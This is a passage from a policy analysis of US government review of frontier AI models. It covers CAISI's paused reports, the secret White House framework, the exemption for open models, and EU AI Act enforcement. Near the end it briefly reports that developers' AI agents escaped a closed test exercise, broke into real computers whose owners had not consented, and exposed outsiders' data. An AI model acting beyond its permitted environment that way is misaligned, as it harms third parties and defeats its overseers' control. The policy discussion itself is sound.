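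In June administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had stopped publishing results (Khanna, 2026).

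The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre's list on NIST's website includes later assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful or useful tasks. But the centre has published no new assessments of the American models that the order was mainly about.

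Before it was relaunched as CAISI in June 2025, the centre published a joint evaluation with AISI of a model they had tested before deployment. Without such reports, the public learns CAISI's view of American models mostly from their developers. For example, Anthropic could quote CAISI researchers' praise for Fable 5's safeguards, but readers had no CAISI report to compare it with.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might soften its findings to suit politicians or the industry.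 Others thought that moving closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders could check whether the findings had been softened only if the centre published them.

### Reasons for secrecy and speed

In the order, the administration makes its case for speed, promising not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and calling for secure technology to be deployed rapidly against threats. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials are trying to limit security risks without losing the technology race to China.

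The White House has said much less about its reasons for secrecy. Forlini could not establish whether it was protecting national security, avoiding comments from outside experts or had some other reason. There are clear reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. If they were published, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry American agencies most.

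That argument applies to only part of the framework. Schools keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus and the pass mark. The White House could likewise publish how long a review normally takes, how partners qualify, what happens when a model fails and how a developer can appeal. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

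A secret threshold also prevents anyone outside the process from checking whether officials treat companies alike. A developer can ask whether its own model is covered, but it can't compare the answer with a rival's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have verifiable evidence for AI's high-stakes outputs, rather than having to trust institutions. The same standard should apply to the government's judgements about AI.

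In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because American developers would lose some of their most effective outside testers if they could not share unreleased models with Britain's AISI.

### Licensing in all but name

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which together amount to a licence. Anthropic's experience also made it risky for OpenAI to refuse a formally voluntary request two weeks later.

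Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as creating an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

The administration can reply that its order expressly rules out licensing and that OpenAI agreed to the delay. The export controls don't legally contradict the order, since they rest on a separate power. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate will consider everything the government can do to it, so "voluntary" fits the order better than what happened in June. Still, two interventions in one month are too few to show how the finished framework works.

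California's permits show that licensing need not be secret. The permits stated where and when Cruise's cars could drive, and the DMV told the company why it was suspending them. The federal arrangement gives officials much of a licensing agency's influence without requiring them to publish standards or reasons. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that developers can lose a flagship product with little notice, under criteria the public has never seen.

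Conner worries that, under secret rules, an administration could treat one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's. He gives no evidence that this has happened. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. The government could then act within days in an emergency, but officials would have to justify a longer suspension.

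### Incumbents and open models

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition wants the framework published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies that have read the rules can plan their tests and release dates around them, while a new competitor has to guess. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes the related argument that government licensing can become a "competitive moat" around established companies.

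Smaller companies did attend the August meeting, and few newcomers can build a model that would reach a high threshold for hacking ability. The interventions in June also hurt the two leading developers, not their smaller rivals. But the advantage from knowing the rules will probably grow as more companies approach the threshold. Large companies may also benefit as customers, if the officials who help choose trusted partners prefer familiar names.

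Three people familiar with the framework told Dahlkamp and colleagues that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. One reason for an exemption is that the United States can't make Chinese developers take part, so reviewing only American open models might help their Chinese competitors. Open models were also less capable than the best closed ones.

But a capability threshold would already exempt weak models, so a separate exemption for open-weight models would matter only for strong ones. The government would also review hosted models but not published weights, even though nobody can undo the publication of weights. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months, so the gap in ability is a poor reason for a lasting exemption.

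### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | United States | European Union |
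|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order and voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| Main point of control | Before release to trusted partners | Once a model is on the market |
| Rules | Framework unpublished | Law and code of practice published |
| Power to restrict a model | None under the order, but export controls in practice | Commission can restrict market access |
| Open models | Reportedly exempt | The most capable ones are covered |

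Published rules make the Commission's decisions easier to challenge, but they don't set a common standard for how safe a model must be. The European code lets developers define the level of risk they consider acceptable. Control after release can also come too late, especially for open models.

The EU process is also slower. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly only asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after the break-ins both had disclosed in the summer. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters. A slow investigation is reasonable for deciding on a fine, but a regulator also needs a quick way to stop ongoing harm.

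The outcome of the investigations may depend on whether the law covers testing before release. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The companies could argue that they never meant to test in the real world, because their agents were supposed to stay inside a closed exercise. The Commission could answer that the agents acted on real computers whose owners had not agreed to take part, and that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks from development as well as from use. The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, since an outsider's stolen data are just as exposed whether or not the model is on sale. But if the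 exemption applies, a developer could run its most dangerous tests without answering to the Commission under the AI Act, and the American review might not have begun either.
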